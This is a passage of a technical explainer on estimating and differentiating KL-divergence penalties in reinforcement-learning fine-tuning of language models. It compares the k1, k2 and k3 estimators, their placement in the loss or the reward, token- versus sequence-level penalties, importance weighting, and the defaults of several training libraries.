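Amini and colleagues also show that the method adds little computation. To produce each token, the model already multiplies a vector of perhaps thousands of numbers by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry, and summing over the vocabulary takes little work by comparison.

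### Top-k estimates

The top-k estimator from Zhang and Ba's experiments saves memory by summing over only the k most likely tokens (for example, k = 32). This works because most of the probability usually falls on a few tokens. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), the 16 most likely tokens covered most of the probability, and storing them took 144 MiB per batch.

The remaining tokens, known as the tail, still contribute to the divergence. Zhang and Ba estimate their share by drawing one extra token z from the tail, in proportion to the policy's probabilities:

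KL_t ≈ Σ π(v)·log(π(v)/π_ref(v)) + m·log(π(z)/π_ref(z)).

The sum covers the top k tokens, and m is the total probability that the policy gives to the tail. This estimate is unbiased for any k. It reduces to k1 when k is 0 and to the exact value when k equals the vocabulary size.

Two ways of treating the tail take less computation. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) recommends leaving it out, which biases the estimate but makes it steadier than one from a single sampled token. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) merges all the tail tokens into one and compares its total probability under the two models.

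To compare them, take a vocabulary of four tokens. Let the policy give them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03, and the reference 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. With k = 2, the tail has a probability of 0.1 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference:

| Method | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.161 | 0 |
| k1 | 0.161 | 0.435 |
| k3 | 0.161 | 0.635 |
| Top 2, tail left out | 0.243 | 0 |
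| Top 2, tail merged | 0.133 | 0 |
| Top 2, sampled tail token | 0.161 | 0.071 |

k3 is noisier than k1 here because the policy has cut the fourth token's probability from 0.2 to 0.03. Leaving out the tail overstates the divergence by half. Merging the tail understates it, by exactly m times the KL divergence between the two models' distributions within the tail. It is more accurate than a single sampled tail token, but after about seven independent draws, the sampled version has the lower mean squared error.

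Zhang and Ba prove that, with the same sampling distribution, the version with a sampled tail never has higher variance than an estimate from one ordinary token. They also explain that a separate tail token is worth drawing because the token the policy has already generated is usually in the top k, in which case it gives no information about the tail. In the four-token example, reusing the generated token would raise the standard deviation from 0.071 to 0.332.

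The best choice depends on how many positions we average over. Averaging over thousands of positions reduces sampling noise but not the bias from a missing tail. A large k reduces both, because little probability is left in the tail. An estimator that measures the size of the divergence well can still give the wrong gradient when training code differentiates it.

### Logs, stopping rules and plots

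Developers also use these estimates to monitor training, and a single batch is often enough. In Amini and colleagues' test, one sample for each of 512 prompts gave k1 a standard deviation of about 2% of the true value. Early in training, when the policy has hardly moved, k1 is much less useful. At the KL of 0.005 in Schulman's first test, k1 would need about 40,000 samples to bring its standard error down to 10% of the true value, while k3 would need about 200. Later, a sudden jump in k3 may come from a single rare token, so it helps to log k1 alongside it or use the exact next-token sum.

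Some decisions during a run also depend on the estimate. Ziegler and colleagues' controller used it to adjust β, and a developer can stop training when the estimated divergence reaches a set limit. Noise tends to trigger this stop too early. Suppose the true KL stays one standard deviation below the limit and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Each batch's estimate then has a 16% chance of exceeding the limit, and there is an 82% chance that at least one of ten will. Averaging the estimates over several batches makes an early stop less likely.

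Studies of overoptimization plot reward against KL from the initial model, so errors in the estimate shift the points along the KL axis. A plot should use the same estimator for every run, even if the runs were trained with different ones. Amini and colleagues measured KL with their own method for every training run they compared, and found the same overall trend with k1. k2 is a poor choice for these plots because its bias changes with distance from the initial model.

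The plot should also state whether the KL is per token or per response. At 0.02 nats per token, the KL is 10 nats for a 500-token response and 20 nats for a 1,000-token response. A policy that only learns to write longer answers can therefore show a rising KL per response while its KL per token stays flat.

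## Turning the estimate into a gradient

Training with a KL penalty requires the penalty's gradient as well as its value. An estimator that gives the right value on average can still give the wrong gradient. The policy's parameters affect both the probabilities in the estimator's formula and how often the policy samples each response. Training code computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which treats the samples as fixed and so misses the effect on sampling.

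### The two parts of the gradient

Let k(y) be k1, k2 or k3 for a response y. Its average over the policy's samples is Σ π(y)·k(y). Both factors depend on the parameters, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇E[k(y)] = Σ π(y)·∇k(y) + Σ k(y)·∇π(y).

The identity ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇log π(y), which also produced the policy gradient, turns both sums into averages:

∇E[k(y)] = E[∇k(y)] + E[k(y)·∇log π(y)].

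Tang and Munos call E[∇k] the path-wise derivative and E[k·∇log π] the score-function derivative. Putting the KL in the loss keeps only the path-wise derivative, because the code differentiates k with the samples held fixed. Putting it in the reward keeps only the score-function derivative, because the code subtracts β·k from the reward as a constant and the policy gradient multiplies the reward by ∇log π. Each placement omits one of the formula's two terms, and how much this matters depends on the estimator.

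For k1, which is log(π/π_ref), the reference does not depend on the parameters, so ∇k1 is just ∇log π. This averages to zero over the policy's samples. The score-function part is therefore the whole gradient:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π/π_ref)·∇log π].

So k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, while k1 in the loss applies no penalty on average and only adds noise.

Differentiating k2, which is half the square of log(π/π_ref), gives log(π/π_ref)·∇log π. Averaged over samples from π, this is the gradient of the KL divergence, so using k2 in the loss is also correct. The average of k2 is not the KL divergence, and the loss leaves out the score-function term, but these two errors cancel in the gradient.

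For k3, write r for π_ref/π as before. The derivative of r − 1 − log r is (1 − r)·∇log π. The 1 contributes nothing on average, which leaves

−E[r·∇log π] = −Σ π_ref(y)·∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of forward KL, although the value of k3 estimates reverse KL. Tang and Munos swap the names "forward" and "reverse". Zhang and Ba derive the same three results for single tokens.

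Since k3 is unbiased, its two parts must add up to the gradient of reverse KL. By subtraction, k3 in the reward gives

∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

### The two-outcome example again

Take the earlier policy, which gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference, which gives each 0.5. Let one parameter, the logit (log-odds) of A, control the policy. The score function is then 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. Each combination gives these gradients of the penalty:

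| Estimator and placement | If A is sampled | If B is sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| k1 in the loss | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.019 | −0.467 | −0.078 |

The true gradient is 0.222. It is positive because making A more likely would increase the divergence, so training lowers A's probability towards 0.5. k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss give the same gradient on every sample.

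k3 in the reward has the wrong sign, so it pushes the policy further from the reference. The values of k3 explain why: 0.095 for A and 0.584 for B. Subtracting them from the reward penalises B more heavily, although the policy already produces B too rarely. k1 avoids this mistake because it is negative for B, which raises B's reward. Never being negative makes k3 a good measure of distance but a poor adjustment to the reward.

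Sometimes the gradient has the right sign but is much too small. If the reference gives A a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.3, putting k3 in the reward produces an average gradient of 0.083, compared with a true value of 0.283.

Putting k3 in both places restores the correct gradient, since 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222. Differentiating the exact sum over the vocabulary also gives the correct gradient for the divergence at one position, because the probabilities appear in the sum and it doesn't depend on a sampled token. A top-k estimate needs more care if it samples a token from the tail.

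### Why the error grows with distance

Forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient close to the reference and very different gradients far from it. With the reference still at 0.5 for each response, the averages are:

| Policy's probability of A | Reverse KL (nats) | True gradient | k3 in the loss | k3 in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.0003 |
| 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0.300 | −0.078 |
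| 0.99 | 0.637 | 0.045 | 0.490 | −0.445 |
| 0.999 | 0.685 | 0.007 | 0.499 | −0.492 |

In the last row, reverse KL barely resists the loss of B, while forward KL resists it strongly. But with k3 in the loss, this resistance occurs only when the policy samples B, once in a thousand responses. That sample has a gradient of about 500, and the other 999 have almost none. Most training code caps the length of the gradient, so this spike would also shrink the reward's contribution to the same update.

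Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compare the methods by the number that multiplies each sample's score function. For k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss, it is log(π/π_ref). For k3 in the loss, it is 1 − π_ref/π:

| Policy's probability relative to the reference | k1 in the reward, k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as high | 4.61 | 0.99 |
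| 10 times as high | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 times as high | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| One tenth | −2.30 | −9 |
| One hundredth | −4.61 | −99 |

The two multipliers match to first order near a ratio of one, so Liu and colleagues call using k3 in the loss a first-order approximation. k3's multiplier never exceeds 1 when a response has become much more likely than under the reference, but it grows very large when a response has become much less likely.

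### Tests with 100 responses and an 8B model

Tang and Munos tested the gradients on an artificial problem with 100 possible responses, where they could compute the exact gradient. They drew random starting and reference policies, used four samples for each gradient by default, and repeated every experiment 100 times.

With more samples, the error of the correct estimator kept falling, but the errors of k1 and k3 in the loss levelled off because averaging removes noise but not bias. When reducing reverse KL was the only training objective, k3 in the loss reduced it more slowly than the correct estimator did. k1 in the loss increased it, probably because the noise made the parameters drift at random.

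They then added a reward and measured how far the policy ended up from π_opt, the best policy under a reverse KL penalty. The correct gradient brought the policy closer to π_opt, and using more samples brought it closer still. Putting k3 in the loss led instead to the policy that is optimal under a forward KL penalty, which has a different formula. Much of the earlier theory, including the rule that k stages with resets act like a single run at β/k, assumes a reverse KL penalty, so it applies only roughly to runs with k3 in the loss, such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

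The difference nearly disappeared when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 maths problems, with a program checking the answers. They plotted reward against reverse KL from the initial model. k3 in the loss and the correct gradient followed similar curves at β = 0.001 and at other values of β. k1 in the loss produced the most KL for a given reward, as expected, since it applies no penalty.

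Tang and Munos suspect that the policy stayed so close to the reference that forward and reverse KL were almost equal. They expect a larger difference in long runs, where the policy moves further, but did not test this. They did find a larger difference in distillation, where an 8B student started far from its 70B teacher. There, using the correct gradient for each token steadily reduced reverse KL, while putting k3 in the loss reduced it only a little.

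### k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss

Liu and colleagues treat a whole response as a single action and prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same gradient when the samples come from the current policy. Training code usually works token by token, and there the two can differ in how they account for a token's effect on later tokens.

Four months before Liu and colleagues presented the equivalence as new, Tang and Munos had shown that k2 in the loss gives the right gradient. *KDRL* (2025), which combines distillation with reinforcement learning, also states that k2 has an unbiased gradient and k3 a biased one.

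Reward scaling can break the equivalence. PPO-style code usually subtracts the KL estimate from the reward and then normalises the result, whereas a KL loss stays outside this step. GRPO normally divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If every response in a group is correct and the code subtracts β·k1 from each reward before scaling, the rewards differ only by the penalty. Dividing by their standard deviation then cancels β, so a tiny coefficient has the same effect as a large one in that group. Developers who move the penalty into GRPO's reward can avoid this by scaling the task reward first and subtracting the penalty afterwards.

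Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 7,300 maths problems, using a checker for both the answer and its format. Every update used 256 fresh responses, and β was 0.5. Training with k1 in the loss looked almost the same as training without a penalty. k2 and k3 in the loss both constrained the policy, so reward rose less than without a penalty.

At the same β, k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, with steadier rewards and response lengths and slightly higher entropy. These results don't show that k2 gives a better model, and a larger β might have kept the k3 run equally close.

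*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports larger differences between the estimators for diffusion language models, which write by refining many positions at once instead of adding one token at a time. With k3 in the loss, training was unstable and the gradient spiked, while with k2 the gradient stayed smooth. With k1, the policy drifted freely and the gradient kept growing. The method applies k3 to whole responses, where it is noisier, so k3 may cause less instability in ordinary GRPO.

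### Four combinations on maths problems

Shah and colleagues ran the most complete comparison. They began with a small artificial model of binary sequences, for which they could calculate the exact gradient. Over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, only k1 in the reward had low bias, and k3 in the reward had the highest bias.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition-style questions, with a program checking the answers. They used a version of REINFORCE that compares each response with the average of the others for the same prompt. Each prompt had five responses, all from the current policy, and β was 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1:

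| Estimator and placement | Correct gradient on average? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable, with the best final scores |
| k3 in the loss | No | Stable, with lower final scores |
| k1 in the loss | No | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

k1 in the loss made Llama's training unstable at every β except 0.1, while Qwen was more robust. In theory, these runs should have behaved like training without a penalty. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra noise caused the instability. Liu and colleagues saw no such harm with a smaller model, so noise of this kind does not always disrupt training.

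Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to high bias and variance. The gradient formula suggests a more specific cause. For a single choice between responses, using k3 in the reward trains the policy to reduce reverse KL minus forward KL. Forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability of a response that the reference still produces approaches zero, so the policy can keep lowering this supposed penalty by making such responses less likely.

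Both stable methods did best at low β. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative average of 6.21% on two sets of maths problems and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's average gains were larger on maths (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). Both models therefore did better with k1 in the reward, but the results do not show that it mainly helps with unfamiliar subjects.

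Another experiment gives better evidence that the gradient itself matters. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1. In some runs they put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient. k3 in the loss alone did worse than k3 in both places, k1 in both places and k1 in the reward alone. k1 in the reward alone did best on maths, and k3 in both places did best on science. Adding the missing part of k3's gradient improved its results, so the formula for k3 cannot be the whole problem.

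These comparisons use the same β for each method rather than matching distance from the reference. Forward KL from the initial model stayed lower with k3 in the loss, so this method may have constrained the model more in one respect. Scores were still rising as β fell to 0.05, the lowest value tested, so a smaller β might have helped k3 catch up. A fair test would tune β separately for each method or compare models at the same KL.

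The results for diversity also conflict. Shah and colleagues found lower entropy with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. Liu and colleagues found slightly higher entropy with k2 in the loss than with k3 in the loss, although k2 in the loss should act like k1 in the reward. The two groups used different models, algorithms and β values, and neither reported pass@k for these comparisons, so their results do not show which gradient preserves more ways of solving a problem.

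The KL penalty may not be worth using on such tasks. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, training without the penalty worked best. Using k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward again tended to hurt performance.

### Is k3 in the loss a bug?

Tang and Munos call the use of k3 in the loss a bug. Schulman added the term r − 1 only to reduce noise in the estimate, yet it supplies the entire penalty when k3 is differentiated. Tang and Munos show this with Schulman's more general estimator, −log r + λ·(r − 1), whose gradient in the loss is λ times that of forward KL. A developer who changed λ from 1 to 0.5 to reduce noise would unintentionally halve the penalty. They contrast their view with that of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who noticed the same reversal but treated it as a design choice.

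The case for keeping k3 is that forward KL is also a legitimate penalty for moving away from the reference. Shah and colleagues' training runs with k3 were stable, and DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero.

Differentiating k3 is a bug if the code is meant to penalise reverse KL, even if the error is small near the reference. If the developer wants a forward KL penalty, k3 in the loss is usable but inefficient, because it can protect a rare response only when the policy samples it. Sampling some responses from the reference would measure forward KL more directly, but would take more compute.

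None of these language-model tests used a learned reward model to train the policy, so they provide little evidence about overoptimization. If a reward model overrates a response, training can make that response far more common. With k1 in the reward, the penalty on that response grows as its probability rises, while the multiplier for k3 in the loss cannot exceed 1. This suggests that k3 gives weaker protection against reward hacking at the same β. To test this, researchers would need to compare gold rewards at equal proxy reward or equal KL.

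The problem mainly affects developers who use GRPO with a reward model and keep GRPO's standard KL loss, since PPO-based RLHF usually puts k1 in the reward.

### What the training libraries do now

Several widely used libraries now leave the KL penalty off by default. According to *GRPO Trainer*, the guide to GRPO in Hugging Face's TRL library, β defaults to 0 and the trainer then does not load a reference model. Setting β above zero adds k3 to the loss. Reference updates are also off by default, though the library offers TR-DPO's mixing weight of 0.6 and interval of 512 steps.

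verl's *Config Explanation*, updated in October 2026, lists separate switches for KL in the loss and KL in the reward, both off by default. If developers turn them on without changing the estimator, they get k3 in the loss, with a coefficient of 0.001, or k1 in the reward. The comments in the example settings recommend the KL loss for GRPO, so anyone who follows them gets the forward penalty.

verl also offers a simple correction. Adding a plus sign to the estimator's name, as in "k3+", keeps the chosen estimate as the reported value but uses the gradient of k2. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains how this works: the code calculates k3 but replaces its derivative with that of k2. The logged value and the gradient are then both unbiased for fresh samples.

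OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* lists settings for the estimator, the coefficient and whether to put the penalty in the loss. One example command, for training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths, puts k2 in the loss with a coefficient of 0.00001. To put k1 in the reward instead, Shah and colleagues advise choosing k1 and leaving the KL loss off.

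## Token-level and sequence-level KL, with fresh and older samples

The gradients in the previous section treat a response as a single choice, but a language model chooses hundreds or thousands of tokens in sequence, and each token becomes part of the context for all later ones. Implementers therefore have to decide whether to penalise a token only for its own departure from the reference policy or also for the departures of later tokens. They also have to account for responses sampled from an older version of the policy.

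### One divergence, two gradients

Write h_t for the prompt and all tokens before position t, and define the log-ratio of the token at that position as

ℓ_t = log(π(y_t|h_t)/π_ref(y_t|h_t)).

These log-ratios add up to log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and given h_t, the average of ℓ_t is KL_t, the next-token divergence at position t. For responses of length T sampled from the policy, this means that

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[KL_1 + KL_2 + … + KL_T].

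Sequence-level KL is the expected sum of the token-level divergences, so the two approaches agree on its value. They differ in the gradient. Let s_t = ∇log π(y_t|h_t) be the score function of one token. The correct gradient from the previous section, E[log(π/π_ref)·∇log π], becomes

E[(ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T)·(s_1 + … + s_T)].

Multiplying this out gives a product ℓ_m·s_t for every pair of positions. If m comes before t, then h_t already determines ℓ_m, and s_t averages to zero, so the product contributes nothing. The remaining terms give the sequence-level gradient:

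E[Σ (ℓ_t + ℓ_(t+1) + … + ℓ_T)·s_t], summed over positions t.

A token-level loss instead differentiates each KL_t with the preceding text held fixed:

E[Σ ℓ_t·s_t].

Tang and Munos call the token-level version a partial gradient because it leaves out how a token affects the text after it. Computing each KL_t exactly over the vocabulary makes the partial gradient less noisy but does not add the missing terms.

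With k3 in the loss, the token-level gradient is the gradient of forward KL at each position in text sampled from the policy. It is not part of a sequence-level gradient, because sequence-level forward KL averages over text sampled from the reference.

### A two-token example

Suppose that the first token is A or B. The policy gives B a probability of 0.4 and the reference gives it 0.5. After A, the two models give the same probabilities for all later tokens. After B, the second token is C or D, and the policy gives C a probability of 0.9 while the reference gives it 0.1. Choosing B therefore usually leads to text that is unlikely under the reference.

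The table shows the number that multiplies the first token's score function under each gradient:

| Response | Probability under the policy | ℓ_1 | ℓ_2 | Token-level multiplier | Sequence-level multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B, C | 0.36 | −0.22 | 2.20 | −0.22 | 1.97 |
| B, D | 0.04 | −0.22 | −2.20 | −0.22 | −2.42 |

The average gradient with respect to the log-odds of B is −0.097 at token level and 0.325 at sequence level. Training moves against the gradient, so the token-level penalty makes B more likely and the sequence-level penalty makes it less likely. The token-level penalty favors B because the policy chooses it less often than the reference does. The sequence-level penalty also accounts for the KL at the next token, which reverses the effect. The two gradients are the same for the second token because nothing comes after it.

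The choice of penalty also affects which policy training converges to when there is a reward. Suppose that only the response B, C earns a reward of 1, that β is 0.5, and that the policy can set each next-token distribution freely. Under both penalties, the policy chooses C after B 45% of the time. The sequence-level penalty gives the exact solution π_opt, which chooses B 62% of the time, while the token-level penalty raises this to 71%. The token-level policy therefore has a higher average reward (0.32 against 0.28) but also a higher KL divergence from the reference (0.38 nats against 0.28). Results that assume π_opt therefore hold only approximately for token-level losses, even when these use reverse KL.

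### When k2 in the loss still equals k1 in the reward

For a single choice, k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward have the same gradient. For a sequence, the answer depends on where the code takes the square. If it squares the log-ratio of the whole response, the loss is

½·(ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T)²,

and its gradient is (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T)·(s_1 + … + s_T). This equals the gradient from subtracting β·k1 for the whole response from the reward, so the equivalence still holds.

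If the code computes k2 for each token's log-ratio and adds the results, as token-level losses do, the gradient is Σ ℓ_t·s_t. This matches k1 in the reward only if the code applies each token's penalty to that token alone. PPO-style code normally sums the rewards and penalties from each position onwards, so the two methods differ. In the example, per-token k2 in the loss would raise the probability of B, whereas k1 in the reward would lower it. These results assume fresh samples from the current policy.

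### What averaging over length does

GRPO averages the loss over each response's tokens. This scales the reward and KL terms equally, so their balance at each token stays the same. But each token of a 1,000-token response counts a tenth as much as a token of a 100-token response. A long response that diverges from the reference therefore gets no stronger total correction than a short one that diverges equally far per token.

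Values of β are not comparable between the two kinds of penalty. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) writes out the objective of REINFORCE++. At each position, REINFORCE++ subtracts from the reward β times the sum of the log-ratios for that token and all later ones. If these log-ratios average 0.01 over a 1,000-token response, the first token's penalty averages 10β, compared with 0.01β in a token-level loss based on the same log-ratios. Both algorithms then divide by length, so the thousandfold difference remains.

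If code divides only the penalty by length and then subtracts it from the reward, the policy can reduce its penalty by padding its responses. For example, a response with a total log-ratio of 10 over 100 tokens averages 0.1 per token. Adding another 100 tokens to which both models assign the same probability halves that average. A KL loss does not create this incentive, because automatic differentiation treats the length of each sampled response as fixed.

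### The dispute over token-level KL

Tang and Munos also compared the two gradients in their distillation test, which used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as the reference for an 8-billion-parameter one. The test had no reward, so the only goal was to reduce the sequence-level reverse KL.

The sequence-level gradient reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level loss. Removing noise made it faster still, either by subtracting the average log-ratio of the other responses to the same prompt or by dropping the products ℓ_m·s_t that average to zero. This is good evidence that the missing terms matter when the policy is far from the reference. It does not show that they improve a model trained on a reward, because the test measured only the divergence, which the sequence-level gradient is designed to reduce.

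Zhang and Ba recommend putting a token-level KL in the loss when reasoning is long and rewards are reliable, even though the sequence-level KL matches the usual objective more exactly. They object that the sequence-level gradient penalises an early token for every later divergence, however distant.

Noise is one reason to take their argument seriously. Suppose the log-ratios of individual tokens vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The sum over a 1,024-token response then has a standard deviation of 6.4, or 0.32 after multiplying by a β of 0.05. For a 16,384-token response, the scaled standard deviation is 1.28, which is larger than the reward for a correct answer. A smaller β reduces this noise but also weakens the penalty.

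Their experimental evidence is much weaker and rests on WARP's poor result in the search experiment. WARP averaged 10.6%, not far above the model's 5.9% before any reinforcement learning, so it barely learned the task. Since WARP also merges policies and moves them back towards the starting model, the comparison cannot show whether its sequence-level penalty caused the poor result. Zhang and Ba also report no sequence-level run on their maths task, although that is where the model writes long reasoning.

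Shah and colleagues' success with k1 in the reward seems to point the other way, since that method uses the sequence-level gradient. But they capped responses at 1,024 tokens and trained on fresh samples with a fixed reference. Zhang and Ba used a moving reference and allowed for older samples. The comparisons also changed different things:

| Test | Reward | Penalties compared | What else differed |
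|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Munos, distillation | None | Sequence-level and token-level reverse KL | Noise reduction in some versions |
| Zhang and Ba, search questions | Checker | WARP's sequence-level KL and GRPO's token-level k3 | Most of the training method |
| Shah and colleagues, maths | Checker | k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss | The direction of KL |

A direct test would compare k1 in the reward with per-token k2 in the loss. Both penalise reverse KL, but only the first accounts for how each token affects the KL at later tokens. The test would need long responses, and it would need to compare models at the same total KL, since the same β sets a different penalty strength in each case.

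None of these tests used a learned reward model, and Zhang and Ba's two conditions often fail in RLHF, where responses are usually shorter than reasoning traces and the reward is less reliable. In the two-token example, the reference produces B followed by C in only 5% of responses, so a reward model trained on the reference's samples would have few examples of it. A token-level loss does nothing to keep the policy from opening with B. This is a reason to keep the sequence-level penalty in RLHF, though the argument still needs to be tested experimentally.

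### Later divergence as credit assignment

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* takes the opposite view to Zhang and Ba on maths with a checker. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, because the checker scores only the final answer. The later log-ratios differ from token to token, so they can provide a more detailed signal. The paper's method, FRPO, replaces the credit for token t with

(normalised reward of the response) − β·(ℓ_t + ℓ_(t+1) + … + ℓ_T).

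This needs no additional model and only a running sum over log-ratios that the training code already has.

FRPO subtracts the penalty only after GRPO has divided the rewards by their group's standard deviation, which avoids the scaling problem described in the previous section. For a prompt that the policy answers correctly with probability p, this standard deviation is about √(p(1−p)), so dividing by it makes training follow the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. Subtracting a small penalty before dividing magnifies the penalty too, by a factor of 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.99. It also merges the log-ratios of all tokens into one number for the whole response.

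The paper uses k1 instead of k3 for the later terms. Because k3 is never negative, its sum tends to grow with the number of remaining tokens, so early tokens get a large penalty whichever tokens they are. k1 can be positive or negative, so its sum can be used to distinguish helpful tokens from harmful ones.

The authors trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 maths problems and measured pass@16 on six benchmarks. The averages over the six are:

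| Method | 1.7B | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.2% | 47.5% | 55.6% |
| GRPO without KL | 49.5% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| GRPO with KL in the loss | 50.9% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| GRPO with KL in the reward before normalisation | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| FRPO | 52.2% | 66.6% | 72.6% |

With the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters, FRPO was best on all six benchmarks and ended with higher entropy. With the 4-billion-parameter model, KL in the loss did better overall and was clearly ahead on the two AIME sets. The largest model's result is evidence against a general rule that later divergence does not help in reasoning, but the smaller models' mixed results don't support the opposite rule. GRPO's usual loss also differentiates k3, so the differences may come from the direction of KL as well as the later terms.

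The three collapses suggest another reading of the dispute, which is that adding KL to the reward can fail in GRPO because of the normalisation, even if the sequence-level gradient is correct.

### Samples from an older policy

After the first gradient step on a batch, PPO and GRPO are training on samples from π_old and no longer from π. Any average over the current policy can still use them, because

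Σ π(y)·f(y) = Σ π_old(y)·(π(y)/π_old(y))·f(y).

The ratio π/π_old is the importance weight. If π_old gave responses A and B probability 0.5 each, and the policy now gives them 0.75 and 0.25, each sampled A counts one and a half times and each sampled B counts half. The identity requires π_old to give nonzero probability to everything that π can produce.

GRPO multiplies each token's reward term by the weight w = π(y_t|h_t)/π_old(y_t|h_t), subject to clipping. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO leaves this weight out of the KL term. It therefore averages k3 under the old policy's token distribution. Their correction replaces k3 with w·k3.

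This changes more than the proportions. The weight depends on the current policy, so differentiating the corrected penalty produces an extra term. With r = π_ref/π and s for the token's score function,

∇(w·k3) = w·(k3·s + ∇k3)

= w·(r − 1 − log r + 1 − r)·s

= w·log(π/π_ref)·s.

Everything except the log-ratio cancels, leaving the gradient of reverse KL. The weight w therefore corrects for older samples and also restores the part of the gradient that k3 in the loss omits without the weight. It restores that part even on fresh samples, where w equals 1 but its derivative is not zero.

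Zhang and Ba prefer to separate these two effects. Treating w as a fixed number in the code corrects the sampling proportions but still penalises forward KL. They therefore use a fixed weight to correct for the age of the samples and, where they want reverse KL, a second factor that always equals 1 but has the required derivative.

Suppose that the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5, the old policy gave it 0.02, and the current policy gives it 0.01. If the batch contains this token, the three versions multiply its score function by very different amounts:

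| KL term | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| k3 without a weight, as in GRPO | −49 |
| k3 with a fixed weight | −24.5 |
| k3 with a differentiated weight | −1.96 |

### DeepSeek-V3.2's version

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on one of DeepSeek's open models, also differentiates the product of the weight and k3. DeepSeek's stated reason is the very large multiplier in the table's first row. It found that the resulting noise can build up, worsen later samples and make training unstable.

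DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, it used a reward model with separate criteria for each prompt. DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that maths could do better with a weak penalty or none. This fits the view that a penalty matters more when the reward is less reliable. The correction was one of several changes meant to stabilise training, so we can't tell from the model's performance how much the correction contributed.

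Two of the other changes also deal with older samples. First, DeepSeek drops the reward term but keeps the KL term for a response if its reward is below average and the average of log(π_old/π) over its tokens exceeds a threshold. For π_old, the code uses the probabilities that the generation software returned, so the test detects both an outdated policy and a mismatch between generation and training software. Second, DeepSeek stores the list of tokens excluded during generation and applies it to π during training. This is needed because generation often excludes very unlikely tokens, which breaks the requirement that π_old cover everything π can produce.

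DeepSeek calls its corrected KL estimate unbiased, which is true for the next-token divergence given the preceding text. The estimate is still biased for sequence-level KL, because the formula leaves out later tokens and does not correct for the old policy having also written the preceding text.

### Why weights for whole responses are noisy

An exact correction for a whole response uses the product of all its token weights. Small differences between the policies multiply, so this product can become very large or very small. Suppose the logarithm of each token weight varies independently and normally, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the weights average 1. A single token weight then has a variance of about 0.0025, but the product over 1,000 tokens has a variance of about 11, so 1,000 such responses contain about as much information as 82 fresh ones. At 4,000 tokens, even 100,000 responses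 contain only about as much information as five fresh ones.

For this reason, as Shah and colleagues explain, practical code uses token weights even when the penalty is sequence-level. With k1 in the reward, this code multiplies the combined reward and penalty at each token by that token's weight. With KL in the loss, it usually applies no weight to the penalty. All the common methods are therefore biased on older samples. FRPO also uses one weight per token, which the FRPO paper describes as a first-order correction. PPO's clipping then also applies to the penalty, so it can remove the effect of both the reward and the penalty for a token.

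Even token-level ratios can make training unstable. Liu, Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on problems with checkable answers, without a penalty towards a reference. Ordinary GRPO, REINFORCE++ and a third algorithm, all with these ratios in the loss, collapsed partway through training. The standard clipping rule does not limit a large ratio when the response has a below-average reward, and capping the ratio at 3 in such cases kept GRPO stable. Versions without the ratio were also stable, but their responses shrank to almost nothing without any clipping.

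Zhang and colleagues likewise clip the importance weights in their own method, which also updates the reference during training. The method outperformed DAPO by up to 6 percentage points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. This shows that a weighted KL penalty can work well, but the method differs from DAPO in too many ways to attribute the gain to the weight alone.

### A penalty that needs no weight

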